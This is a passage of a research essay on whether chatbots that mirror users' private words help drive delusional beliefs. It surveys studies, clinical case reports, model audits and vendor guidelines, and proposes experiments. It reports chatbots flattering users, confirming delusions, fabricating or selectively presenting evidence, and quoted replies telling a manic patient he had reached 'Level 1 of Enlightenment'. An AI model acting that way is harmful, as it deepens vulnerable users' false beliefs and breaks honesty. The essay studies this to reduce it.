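In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, Moore and colleagues added up to 400 of the messages that preceded each stretch of conversation. The model's behaviour got worse in several ways. With 350 added messages, for example, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A longer history could have this effect just because more of its replies are bad ones to imitate. Moore and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of length and the effect of earlier behaviour together:

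P(behaviour) = a + b × (added messages / 100) + c × (share of earlier replies with that behaviour / 0.1)

Here *b* is the change in the probability of a bad reply for every 100 added messages when the share of earlier bad replies stays the same. It was about 4 percentage points for the delusional category, which combines endorsing delusions, metaphysical themes, and false claims about the chatbot's sentience or abilities. If 30% of the chatbot's earlier replies were delusional in each of two histories, but one history had 300 more messages, the chatbot would be about 12 percentage points more likely to produce delusional content after the longer one. Expressions of love, friendship or a unique bond rose by about 6 points per 100 messages, while sycophancy showed no clear change.

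The control is incomplete because it fixes the share of bad replies but not their number. At a share of 30%, ten earlier replies include three bad ones, and 150 include 45. A longer history therefore still gives the model more bad examples to follow, and probably repeats any private term more often. To separate these influences, researchers could replace the term with a plain description throughout a long history and change nothing else.

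The studies of ordinary chats found that chatbots' reuse of users' words changed little over ten turns. Both findings can be true, because 100 messages is about 50 exchanges, much longer than ten turns. A chatbot could also repeat the user's words at a steady rate while becoming more willing to accept what they imply.

### How rare severe distortion is

The 19 transcripts cannot show how often ordinary conversations go this way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models read the conversations so that the researchers could work mostly from summaries and protect users' privacy.

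The model flagged a severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300, meaning that the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user fabricated information. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as saying they believed it or acting on it. OpenAI has estimated that a share similar to the first figure, 0.07% of weekly users, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that estimate counts people rather than conversations.

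Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a moderate case rated severe would still count toward that figure. Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation separately, so they could not detect a belief that grew over a month of daily chats.

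They looked more closely at 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, which the model had sorted into 132 groups. Sycophantic agreement was the most common cause of distortion, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. The distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations, and users seldom tested their beliefs. When people asked the chatbot for moral verdicts or decisions, the distortion mostly stayed at the same level.

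One group of users believed that others were watching or persecuting them. The chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as evidence, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users went from an initial suspicion to stories of organised stalking and secret handlers. They took each confirmation as proof, and so counted the chatbot's repetition of their own claims as evidence, as in the calculation for "threading".

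Unlike in the threading example, the users here seem to have done most of the elaboration, while the chatbot mainly supplied the verdicts. If that is typical, the belief behind a private term may grow even when the chatbot adds little to the term. But a model wrote these descriptions, and their short quotations are illustrations rather than exact extracts, so they can't be used to determine who first said "handler".

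### Two patients' words

Clinical case reports can be more useful for this, because they quote real messages and describe what the patient was asking. Pierre and colleagues reported the case of a woman who asked ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her dead brother. It later told her to knock again at a door. People knock when they expect someone to answer, so if the chatbot was building on her word, it had gone from offering information to suggesting that she could reach a person.

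The chatbot seems to have introduced the phrase "digital resurrection tools", which gave her a technical name for what she hoped for. It is hard to tell from the published fragments whether she took up that phrase or the image of the door.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* quotes more extensively. The patient, a man in his thirties, gave his doctors the transcript of a discussion with GPT-4o. The discussion began after he took psilocybin and other drugs and continued while he was in the emergency department.

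| What he asked | Part of ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| Whether he had "completed life" | "you've completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" |
| Whether he could become a billionaire by sharing his insights | "You have a billion-pound brain, a billion-heart message" |
| Whether his clarity was comparable to an AI's | "It's augmented human clarity" |
| What mania is | "You're not broken. You're expanding…" |

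The first reply repeats his word "completed", which people also use of video games, and extends the comparison. Taken literally, it contradicts him, since it says he has finished only one level. But it also says that there are more levels and that the game is enlightenment. The next two replies reuse "billion" and "clarity" in a similar way. The doctors paraphrased most of his questions, so he may not have used exactly these words.

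ChatGPT treated "mania" differently. It wrote that people with mania usually lose insight, and that his asking about it was a strength. When he asked why he was in hospital, it replied that without the context of his "inner awakening", his state "can look like mania or psychosis". ChatGPT adopted his grander words to describe him but treated the clinical words as other people's mistaken description. A simple count of repeated words would miss this difference, because it would count "mania" as uptake just like "clarity".

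The chatbot could also keep one of his terms while weakening its meaning. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed, but only in the sense that his perception had shifted so much that "reality feels upgraded". He had slept about five hours in six nights and may not have noticed that this was closer to a no than a yes.

The patient may have picked up two expressions from the chatbot. He told the doctors that he was using ChatGPT for "post-psychedelic integration", and in the transcript it had recommended "integration" strategies for after taking the drug. It also insisted that he was using technology as a mirror, and he described it to staff in the same way. These are among the few signs in any published case that a patient repeated a chatbot's language to someone else, but neither is conclusive, because people who take psychedelics already use "integration" in this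 sense and it is unclear from the report who mentioned the mirror first.

He also refused an antipsychotic drug at first, partly because of the chatbot's advice. The doctors consider the drugs he had taken the more likely cause of his illness, and they cannot say how much the chatbot contributed, if at all. He did not ask for a supportive or mystical style in the transcript, though he may have done so in another chat.

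After his first hospital stay, he called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He kept the word "spiritual" but added the clinical word "psychosis". He later gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

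## Whether mirrored vocabulary is a cause or a by-product

In the manic patient's transcript, ChatGPT repeated his words and agreed with him in the same replies, so it is impossible to tell which of the two affected him, if either did. The other published cases have the same problem. Shared vocabulary may have helped cause these beliefs, or it may only have accompanied whatever caused them.

### The case for a causal role

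Augustin and colleagues propose an amplification spiral that combines sycophancy, personalised content and linguistic alignment, their term for mirroring a user's language. They treat the three as distinct, since a chatbot could mirror someone's words without agreeing with them.

One of Augustin and colleagues' examples comes from a media report about a man who panicked because he could no longer reach "Xia", a Gemini persona he regarded as his partner. The chatbot answered, "You have reached me. I am right here. Read my words." They cite this as alignment because the chatbot usually wrote at length but now matched his short sentences. By repeating his word "reach", the chatbot also confirmed his belief that there was a Xia to reach, so the same words both mirrored and validated him.

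In another case, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt. It agreed that the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis", and reportedly found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies. Agreement alone would not have produced these details, which is why Augustin and colleagues treat personalised content as a separate part of the spiral.

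The best argument that a private term itself matters is probably that it lets agreement accumulate. A chatbot might agree on Monday that a phone call was odd and on Thursday that a stranger's book was odd. If the user calls both events "threading", the two replies become support for the existence of threading. The experiments on labels and shared reality also give reason to expect an effect, since names can change how people sort things, and a receptive listener can change what a speaker remembers.

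Augustin and colleagues stress that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They also suggest that sycophancy may matter more than the other two parts.

### Technological folie à deux

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which then becomes part of the chatbot's context. Two of the researchers say they have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British mental health clinics.

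The researchers tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing an employee and the other a chatbot. Each conversation began with the employee wondering why the team had not invited them to lunch. The employees started with different levels of paranoia, and each chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

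Dohnány and colleagues then found that each party's rating predicted the other's next rating, after controlling for the other's own previous rating. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. But the same model wrote and judged both sides, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia. The conversations could also escalate without private terms, since they used phrases anyone would understand, such as missing a lunch.

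Augustin and colleagues object to taking the term *folie à deux* literally when it is applied to chatbots. In the classic form, a dominant partner passes an existing delusion to someone else, whereas a chatbot has no belief to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues largely accept this, and use "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play the role of someone who believes. The objection is a stronger argument against the diagnosis than against the idea that chatbots influence what users believe, since a forged letter can convince its reader even if the forger doesn't believe it. It does rule out one explanation of shared vocabulary, in which a convinced partner teaches the user its terms.

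### Agreement may be enough

Mirrored vocabulary may be unnecessary if a chatbot's agreement can make people more certain without it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot affirmed their views on gun control, another's questioned them, and a third's had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

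*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an affirming chatbot raised people's certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made their attitudes 2.68 points more extreme. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not reliably make attitudes more extreme.

The third experiment separated the effects of validation and facts. Some of the chatbots offered facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. People who talked with an affirming chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked with a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that only repeats "threading" warmly might therefore please the user without convincing her.

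Validation may have a stronger effect when people are judging themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that even one interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict. Iyer describes an earlier version of the work, in which participants also became more certain that they were in the right. A user who asks about her own coincidences is partly asking about herself, so she may respond more like these participants than like people discussing gun control.

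### Choosing the evidence

A chatbot can also mislead by its choice of examples. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone might guess that they go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 presented another sequence. Participants rated their confidence in their rule from 0 to 100 in each of three rounds.

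| What the chatbot presented | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sequences chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both the true rule and the mistaken guess, so the chatbot could make people more confident in a wrong answer without presenting a false example. The drop for random numbers is less certain, because 16.1% of that group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose sequences fitted their guess.

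Batista and Griffiths explain the result with a simple model. An honest source draws its examples from the world, but a sycophantic one draws them from what the user's hypothesis predicts. If the user doesn't know this, each example looks like independent support. Suppose 100 users each think there is a 30% chance that threading is real, and each has a 30% chance of telling the chatbot that it is real and a 70% chance of telling it that it is not. The model predicts that, in the long run, about 30 will become certain that threading is real and about 70 will become certain that it is not. Their average belief is still 30%, so they have become more confident without learning anything.

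### When a perfect reasoner spirals

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model to test whether careful reasoning would protect a user. The modeled user is Bayesian, meaning that she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts by giving a 50% chance to each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence.

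Each piece of evidence points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. If a user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, each report multiplies her odds in favour of the answer it supports by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, misleading reports must outnumber accurate ones by 12 before she is 99% sure of the falsehood, because 99% certainty requires odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130.

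The chatbot's level of sycophancy, π, is the probability that it picks whichever report best supports the user's latest opinion, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it reports a true piece of evidence at random. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), the user almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood. This happened reliably more often at a π of 0.1, and in half of conversations at a π of 1, where the reports carry no information about the truth and the user's first opinion tends to decide the outcome. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage.

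Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not solve it. Suppose the user voices the false view and a fully sycophantic chatbot has two true pieces of evidence to choose from. At least one will support her 64% of the time, since 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. An impartial chatbot would support her 40% of the time.

Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. She then estimated its sycophancy along with the answer to her question, and spiralled much less often. When the level of sycophancy, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels the rate fell, because constant agreement is easy to detect. The chatbot that reported only true evidence made this wary user spiral more often than the one that invented evidence, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

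The messages in this model are reports with no wording, so it can't show whether wording matters to people, but it does show that a spiral can in principle happen without shared vocabulary. As in the other two studies, the main cause is one-sided evidence. For the "threading" user, a chatbot that keeps reminding her of coincidences before big decisions should matter more than one that only uses her word.

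But a name can affect which evidence the chatbot selects. Once "threading" covers phone calls, books and chance meetings, the chatbot has many more events to offer as examples. The vocabulary would then be more than a by-product, because it would contribute to the belief by adding to the one-sided evidence for it.

### Feedback without a conversation

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed that a small bias can grow with almost no language. Fifty people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

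A new group of people then gave their own answer for each set, saw the program's answer, and could change theirs. Before they saw any of the program's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials with the program and 61.4% in the last. These figures count the answers people gave before they saw the program's answer for that set, so they had absorbed its bias and were not just deferring to it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's did not become more biased.

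Expectations also mattered. When the researchers described the program as another person, the final figure was 55.3%. In a separate task with moving dots, people thought an accurate program had influenced them more than a biased one, though both had influenced them equally.

The program did not flatter anyone or adapt to its user, so this was not sycophancy. It also differs from a chat about threading, because the people who supplied the original bias were not the people who later absorbed it. Still, if a one-word verdict can shift judgements this much, the fact that someone grows more convinced during a long chat is weak evidence that the shared terms caused it.

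### Causes outside the conversation

Illness could produce both the new word and the conviction. A person becoming manic may coin terms, write for hours and feel certain they have discovered something, whatever the chatbot replies. Sleep loss could do the same, and several of the best-documented cases involved it. Augustin and colleagues also list drug use, a family history of psychosis and social isolation as possible risk factors.

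Dohnány and colleagues note that isolated people may chat with a bot more often and for longer, which gives any private term more chances to appear. Isolated people also have fewer friends who might ask what "threading" means. Augustin and colleagues reviewed media reports that included a 47-year-old man who had spent more than 300 hours with a chatbot. By then, the number of times he had used a term would partly reflect how long he had gone without other company.

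The conviction could also come before the mirrored vocabulary. A user who is already sure that threading is real has more reason to mention it, and to do so without adding "maybe" or explaining what she means. The chatbot then repeats the word because it appears so often in her messages. The repetition would therefore correlate with strong belief without causing it.

Existing results make this reverse causation plausible. In the analysis by Mehta and colleagues, users' delusional messages had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on users. Augustin and colleagues cite work by Dubois and others suggesting that models are more sycophantic when users state their beliefs with greater certainty and in the first person. A convinced user might therefore receive both more agreement and more repetition of her terms, which would make the repetition look like a cause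 of her belief.

A user's wording could even prompt the chatbot's agreement. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used simulated users with various political outlooks who never stated their ideology. The chatbots still adjusted their agreement and their confidence in factual claims, and moved towards the users' initial views in 60% to 90% of conversations. A user who treats "threading" as an ordinary noun may likewise reveal her belief without stating it. The word would then have a causal role, but through sycophancy.

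### An experiment with four chatbots

An experiment could separate most of these accounts by varying wording and agreement independently, though no published study appears to have used the design proposed here. Volunteers would keep a diary of small coincidences for a week and name any pattern they noticed. They would rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the pattern reflected more than chance, talk with one of four chatbots, and then rate it again.

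Two of the chatbots would use the volunteer's own term, and two would use a plain phrase such as "these coincidences". Within each pair, one would agree that the pattern was real and the other would take no side. The table shows invented changes in confidence, in points, relative to the chatbot that uses the plain phrase and takes no side.

| If the cause is | Mirrored, neutral | Plain, agreeing | Mirrored, agreeing |
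|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and agreement, separately | +4 | +4 | +8 |
| Agreement, which mirroring strengthens | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Agreement alone | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Illness, sleep loss or earlier conviction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is closest to the amplification spiral, in which the parts produce their effect together. The last row is all zeros because random assignment would spread tired, ill and already convinced people about evenly across the groups. Their confidence might still rise during the study, but by the same amount whichever chatbot they used.

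Avoiding the volunteer's word could look like disapproval, which would make plain wording seem less neutral than it is. To check this, the plain-wording chatbots could use the term once at the start and then switch to the ordinary phrase. All the chatbots would need to give the same number of supporting examples for a given stance, since the work on political attitudes suggests that one-sided facts account for most of the effect. None could add new claims about the pattern, or the experiment would be testing elaboration. A later version could add such claims on purpose.

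The study would have to be large. If individual changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly what Batista and Griffiths found in their confirming group, then detecting the extra 4 points in the second row with 80% probability takes about 784 people per chatbot:

n = (2.8 × 2 × 20 / 4)² = 784

That is more than 3,100 people in total. For ethical reasons, they would also have to be at low risk of psychosis, so the result might not apply to the most vulnerable people.

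The nearest experiments are much smaller and did not test users' own terms. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept a fixed style or adapted to their use of function words. People were less satisfied with the adaptive version and, oddly, judged it less adaptive. Trust did not reliably differ. But on average the two versions matched users' style about equally well, so this was a weak test of mirroring. The researchers also did not measure beliefs.

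In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied both agreement and tone in 224 conversations with chatbots about driverless cars. Among neutral chatbots, people found the one that adopted their opinion more authentic than the one that stayed balanced (4.09 versus 3.71 out of 7). Among complimentary chatbots, the order was reversed (3.55 versus 4.03). Attitudes towards driverless cars did not reliably change overall. The reversal is a good reason to test mirrored and unmirrored wording in both tones, because mirroring might also seem sincere from a neutral chatbot and manipulative from a complimentary one.

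### An analysis of real transcripts

An experiment lasting an hour cannot reproduce three weeks of conversation, so researchers would also need long transcripts. This second test is a proposal too, and nobody seems to have published one like it. For each private term, raters would score how certain the user sounded about the thing it names, whether the chatbot's reply used the term, and whether the reply endorsed the user's claim. Researchers would then fit an equation such as:

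later certainty = a + b × current certainty + c × uptake + d × endorsement

If shared wording has an effect of its own, *c* should be above zero, meaning that users sound more certain after the chatbot uses their term, even when comparing replies that agree with them equally. If agreement matters instead, *d* should be positive and *c* close to zero. Under reverse causation, users' certainty should predict the chatbot's next use of the term, but that use should not predict their later certainty. Illness or sleep loss could still produce a positive *c*, so the analysis would need information about both. Message times would roughly indicate sleep.

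The measure of privateness could help identify the terms, but the raters should not see them. If "threading" appears in every message, a rater may take the repetition as a sign of conviction, which would make the analysis circular. Replacing the term with a blank would reduce this risk. The transcripts that Moore and colleagues collected could serve for a first attempt, although 19 users are too few to represent the range of people who coin such terms, and none of the 19 stayed well.

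Controlling for endorsement could also hide part of a real effect. If using the term makes a chatbot more likely to endorse the idea later, as narrative debt would suggest, some of the term's influence passes through those endorsements. Researchers should therefore fit the equation with and without endorsement and report both results.

A stronger version would use the randomness in how chatbots write. Given the same conversation, a model might use "threading" in six out of ten attempts at the next reply. Researchers could estimate that probability by generating many replies, then compare occasions when the real reply included the word with occasions when the word was equally likely but did not appear. The user's sleep, health and earlier conviction could not explain a difference between the two groups, because the model had the same chance of using the word in both. Replies that include the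 word may also agree with the user more, so researchers would still need to account for agreement. They would also need the original model, with any hidden instructions and stored memories it had at the time.

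## How a chatbot could respond to a user's private terms

Besides adopting the word or calling it nonsense, a chatbot that receives a message about threading can ask what the user means, restate her account in ordinary words, attribute the term to her ("what you call threading"), keep fiction marked as fiction, or decline to extend the term. The user can also start a new chat without stored memory. No published study appears to have tested any of these six options separately with real users, so the case for them rests mostly on findings about how words catch on and how they might strengthen beliefs.

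### What each response would change

Asking the user what her word means could change how she sees it. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, people became less satisfied with a jargon-filled explanation after trying to write one themselves. Defining "threading" might likewise show the user how little the word explains.

Some questions invite a user to elaborate on a belief. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives sample replies to a user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts. The acceptable reply tests the belief by asking about times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related to the user's thoughts. The unacceptable one agrees with the user, then asks whether it happens more "at certain times or with specific channels", which gives the user a reason to add to the belief.

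Restating a user's private term in ordinary words would slow the chatbot's uptake of it. If the chatbot writes "your friend phoned after you dreamt about him", it keeps that event separate from others the user groups under the same term, such as the one with the stranger's book, and agreement about one event does not become support for both. But a restatement can add its own claim. For example, "this pattern of coincidences" would make a claim about how the events are related.

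Attributing a term to the user lets the chatbot keep using it while reminding her that it is her own, which should make her less likely to treat the chatbot's use of it as a second opinion. A summary or saved memory could lose this reminder by shortening "what the user calls threading" to "threading". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to someone who believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply reuses the user's words to contradict the belief, putting "targeted" in quotation marks and saying that nothing external can "steal or insert your thoughts".

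Labeling fiction as fiction matters most when a user begins to treat an invention as real. When Shimgekar and colleagues' simulated user said that the imagined café felt like a memory, GPT-5 could have continued the story while still calling it a story. This would have been similar to the greater care it showed once it had the user's DelusionScore.

A chatbot that declines to extend a user's term can still use a word like "threading" without adding types, rules or causes, though the user may go on adding them herself.

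Starting a new conversation removes the chatbot's earlier agreement from the context, provided that memory is off. *What Claude saw below*, an essay about giving Claude an open-ended prompt, describes replies full of names, events and projects from its saved memory. A new conversation also has a drawback, because a chatbot that sees only today's message cannot detect that one word has been guiding the user's decisions for a month. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that some models treated the conversation history as a view to adopt, while others treated it as evidence to evaluate and became safer as it grew.

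### The "threading" exchange rewritten

The chatbot could first ask the user what she means by "threading" instead of calling it a striking experience. It could say, "Those are odd coincidences. What makes something threading, and what kind of coincidence wouldn't count?" If she answers that threading has to involve someone she has just been thinking about, she now has a rule that a later event can fail to meet.

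When she mentions the job offer, the chatbot could attribute the term to her instead of writing about "your threading pattern": "You've told me about a few events that you call threading. I can't tell whether they have anything to do with the job. What would you choose if none of them had happened?" This reply uses her word without adding a pattern or a rule. She may still turn down the flat because of threading, but she will have less reason to think the chatbot confirmed it.

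### The benefits of using a person's words

A chatbot that questioned every unfamiliar word would soon become tiresome. Suppose a programmer's team calls its clean-up script "the janitor". The programmer needs the chatbot to use that name, because a plain description might point to the wrong script. Specialists depend on such terms the way the tangram players depended on "the ice skater".

Using someone's words can also make them feel understood, so they may say more. Clinicians often begin with a patient's own account for this reason. Aquilina and colleagues summarise guidance that recommends "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging that an experience is real to the patient without agreeing with the delusion. They cite research on acute psychiatric care in which psychiatrists asked what patients believed and how it affected them, but questioned the beliefs only cautiously. A blunt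 challenge can make a patient defensive and damage the relationship.

A psychiatrist could use a patient's private term, such as "threading", when asking about the idea without endorsing it. The psychiatrist can also speak to the patient's relatives, and the appointment ends after an hour. But a chatbot has only the user's account, and it can keep repeating the term for hours.

As a compromise, the chatbot could use a private term when asking questions or attributing a claim to the user, but never as the subject of its own claims. It could ask, "Would you have taken the flat if it weren't for threading?" but not say, "Threading gets stronger before decisions." The chatbot would not need this rule for "the janitor", since the team can check what the script does. Nobody seems to have tested this suggestion.

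### Extra instructions for simulated conversations

Aquilina and colleagues, who proposed the idea of narrative debt, also tried to improve the replies of the four open models in their simulations. In some versions, the model first judged how distressed the user was or whether the user held a delusion. In others, it wrote itself advice on how to reply, with or without making one of these judgements first. Another version gave the model fixed safety instructions.

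The odds that a chatbot would urge the user to seek help were 1.88 times as high when it judged distress and 1.71 times as high when it had the fixed instructions. Advice alone had no reliable effect. Confirmation of delusions fell reliably only in the version where the model first judged whether the user held a delusion and then wrote itself advice.

Recognising distress was not enough to prevent harmful replies to users with delusions. When the user had no delusion, judging distress multiplied the odds of a worse score for enabling harm by 0.36. When the user had one, the researchers' statistical model multiplies that figure by a further 2.69:

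0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97

A result this close to 1 means that the benefit had almost disappeared.

The most successful version also requires the chatbot to tell delusion from distress, which some models do badly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that contained delusions, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed. A chatbot that wrongly flags messages in this way might treat a harmless private term as a symptom.

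More reasoning before each reply does not reliably reduce delusional content. When Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations to GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high, delusional content fell by 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of these tests varied whether the chatbot used the user's own terms, but one grader in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, commented on the effect of doing so. The grader thought that a sentence from GPT-5 had redirected a user but also reinforced the delusion by "using similar vocabulary as the user". This is one person's impression, but a chatbot can reject an idea and still use its vocabulary, which is a real difficulty with attribution. Researchers could test this by replaying the same conversations with and without an instruction to use ordinary words.

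### Four patterns over thirty days

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) reports how 15 models behaved without such help. In late 2025, each model received the same 30 messages, one for each day of an invented user's decline. The user, who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, starts by asking about online privacy. By day 10 he is asking whether someone is targeting people like him, and by day 29 he is certain that algorithms control nearly everyone except himself and the chatbot.

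Four psychology students rated every reply on a four-point scale. The lowest rating went to replies that treated his messages as ordinary questions about technology, and the highest went to replies that consistently treated them as signs of a mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when a model advised him to use chatbots less or stop. They describe four patterns.

| Pattern | Models | First clinical wording | Days with advice to step away |
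|---|---|---|---|
| Early clinical wording and disengagement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Recognition without advice to step away | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Late or unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Building on the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |

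Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not follow these patterns. They adopted clinical wording on days 5 and 6 and kept using it. Opus 4.5 offered much more emotional support than Sonnet 4.5, although the raters often disagreed about what counted as support.

All six models in the late group changed on or after day 21, when the user first asks whether the chatbot is different from other algorithms. They may have been responding more to the claims about themselves than to the weeks of growing suspicion. If so, they might never have reacted to a user whose private system was about coincidences and didn't involve the chatbot.

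Sterna and colleagues also calculated an "entrainment" score, which measures how much closer in meaning a reply is to that day's message than to the user's other messages. It does not measure shared words. The score averaged 0.24 when models treated the messages as ordinary questions and 0.09 when the models' clinical wording was well established. The GPT-5.1 models kept high scores even after recognising the problem. But this method scores "they are watching you" and "nobody is watching you" as close in meaning, so the high scores may show only that GPT-5.1 continued to discuss the user's concerns.

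The researchers consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature. On day 3 the user has said only that he slept badly and kept thinking someone was watching him through his devices, and that he wonders how far companies can influence people. Sterna and colleagues argue that someone at this stage needs reassurance that odd experiences can pass, and help becoming willing to seek care. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, Haiku 4.5's more clinical replies also scored higher than GPT-5.5's for dismissing emotions (0.71 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2), although human raters agreed only weakly on this measure.

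A sudden switch from "threading" to "symptoms" could plausibly drive a user away, but this study could not detect that because the scripted user returns every day and gets worse whatever the chatbot writes. The study also had no script in which a worried user turns out to be well, so it could not measure false alarms. Each model had only one conversation, and the user never coined a term.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

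The *Model Spec* tells models to affirm a user's emotions without affirming or escalating "any ungrounded belief" that might cause distress. If the user who suspects the newscasters also becomes stressed, asking about misses is no longer enough, and the model should suggest talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. In mental health discussions, the model should not diagnose the user or "change or quit the conversation". That rule may partly explain why GPT-5.1 never advised the scripted user to step away. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering his last message.

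OpenAI's guidance on delusions does not discuss private terms, but its examples show how easily wording can cause trouble. The acceptable reply to the first newscaster message begins, "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link". "Noticed" implies that the link exists, so the reply partly concedes the user's claim. Saying "you've had the feeling that" instead would avoid this.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the instructions that Claude Opus 4.7 received in the company's apps from April 2026. Under these instructions, if someone shows signs of mania or psychosis without knowing it, Claude should avoid reinforcing the beliefs and share its concerns openly. It should not treat reasonable disagreement as a loss of contact with reality, which gives people with unusual theories some protection. Claude should also avoid reflective listening that amplifies negative experiences, but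 that rule would not obviously cover threading, because the user finds it exciting.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have measures for long conversations. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a chat went on, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to recognise risks that emerge gradually. Anthropic can add a reminder to a user's message in a long chat to help Claude remember its instructions. *The Long Conversation Problem*, a blog post by a user who had seen such reminders, compares Claude to a worker ordered to stop being friendly to customers and "Be suspicious." This is only one person's complaint, but it shows how a change of tone during a chat can feel to someone who is well.

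These documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI wrote in the *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic makes a similar admission in *Claude's Constitution*.

### Evidence from real users

OpenAI's own figures come closest to a test with real users. It estimated that a 2025 update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations on ChatGPT. On a separate set of more than 1,000 hard test conversations, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 27% to 92%. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that such figures do not show whether the standards are right, and suggests that the second increase reflects training too closely to the test. Clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

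Even if the standards are right, OpenAI measured what ChatGPT wrote, not what its users went on to believe. Moore and colleagues replayed real people's messages, but those people never saw the new replies. Mehta and colleagues modelled only the effects of chatbots' endorsements, and say researchers still need to study refusals and corrections.

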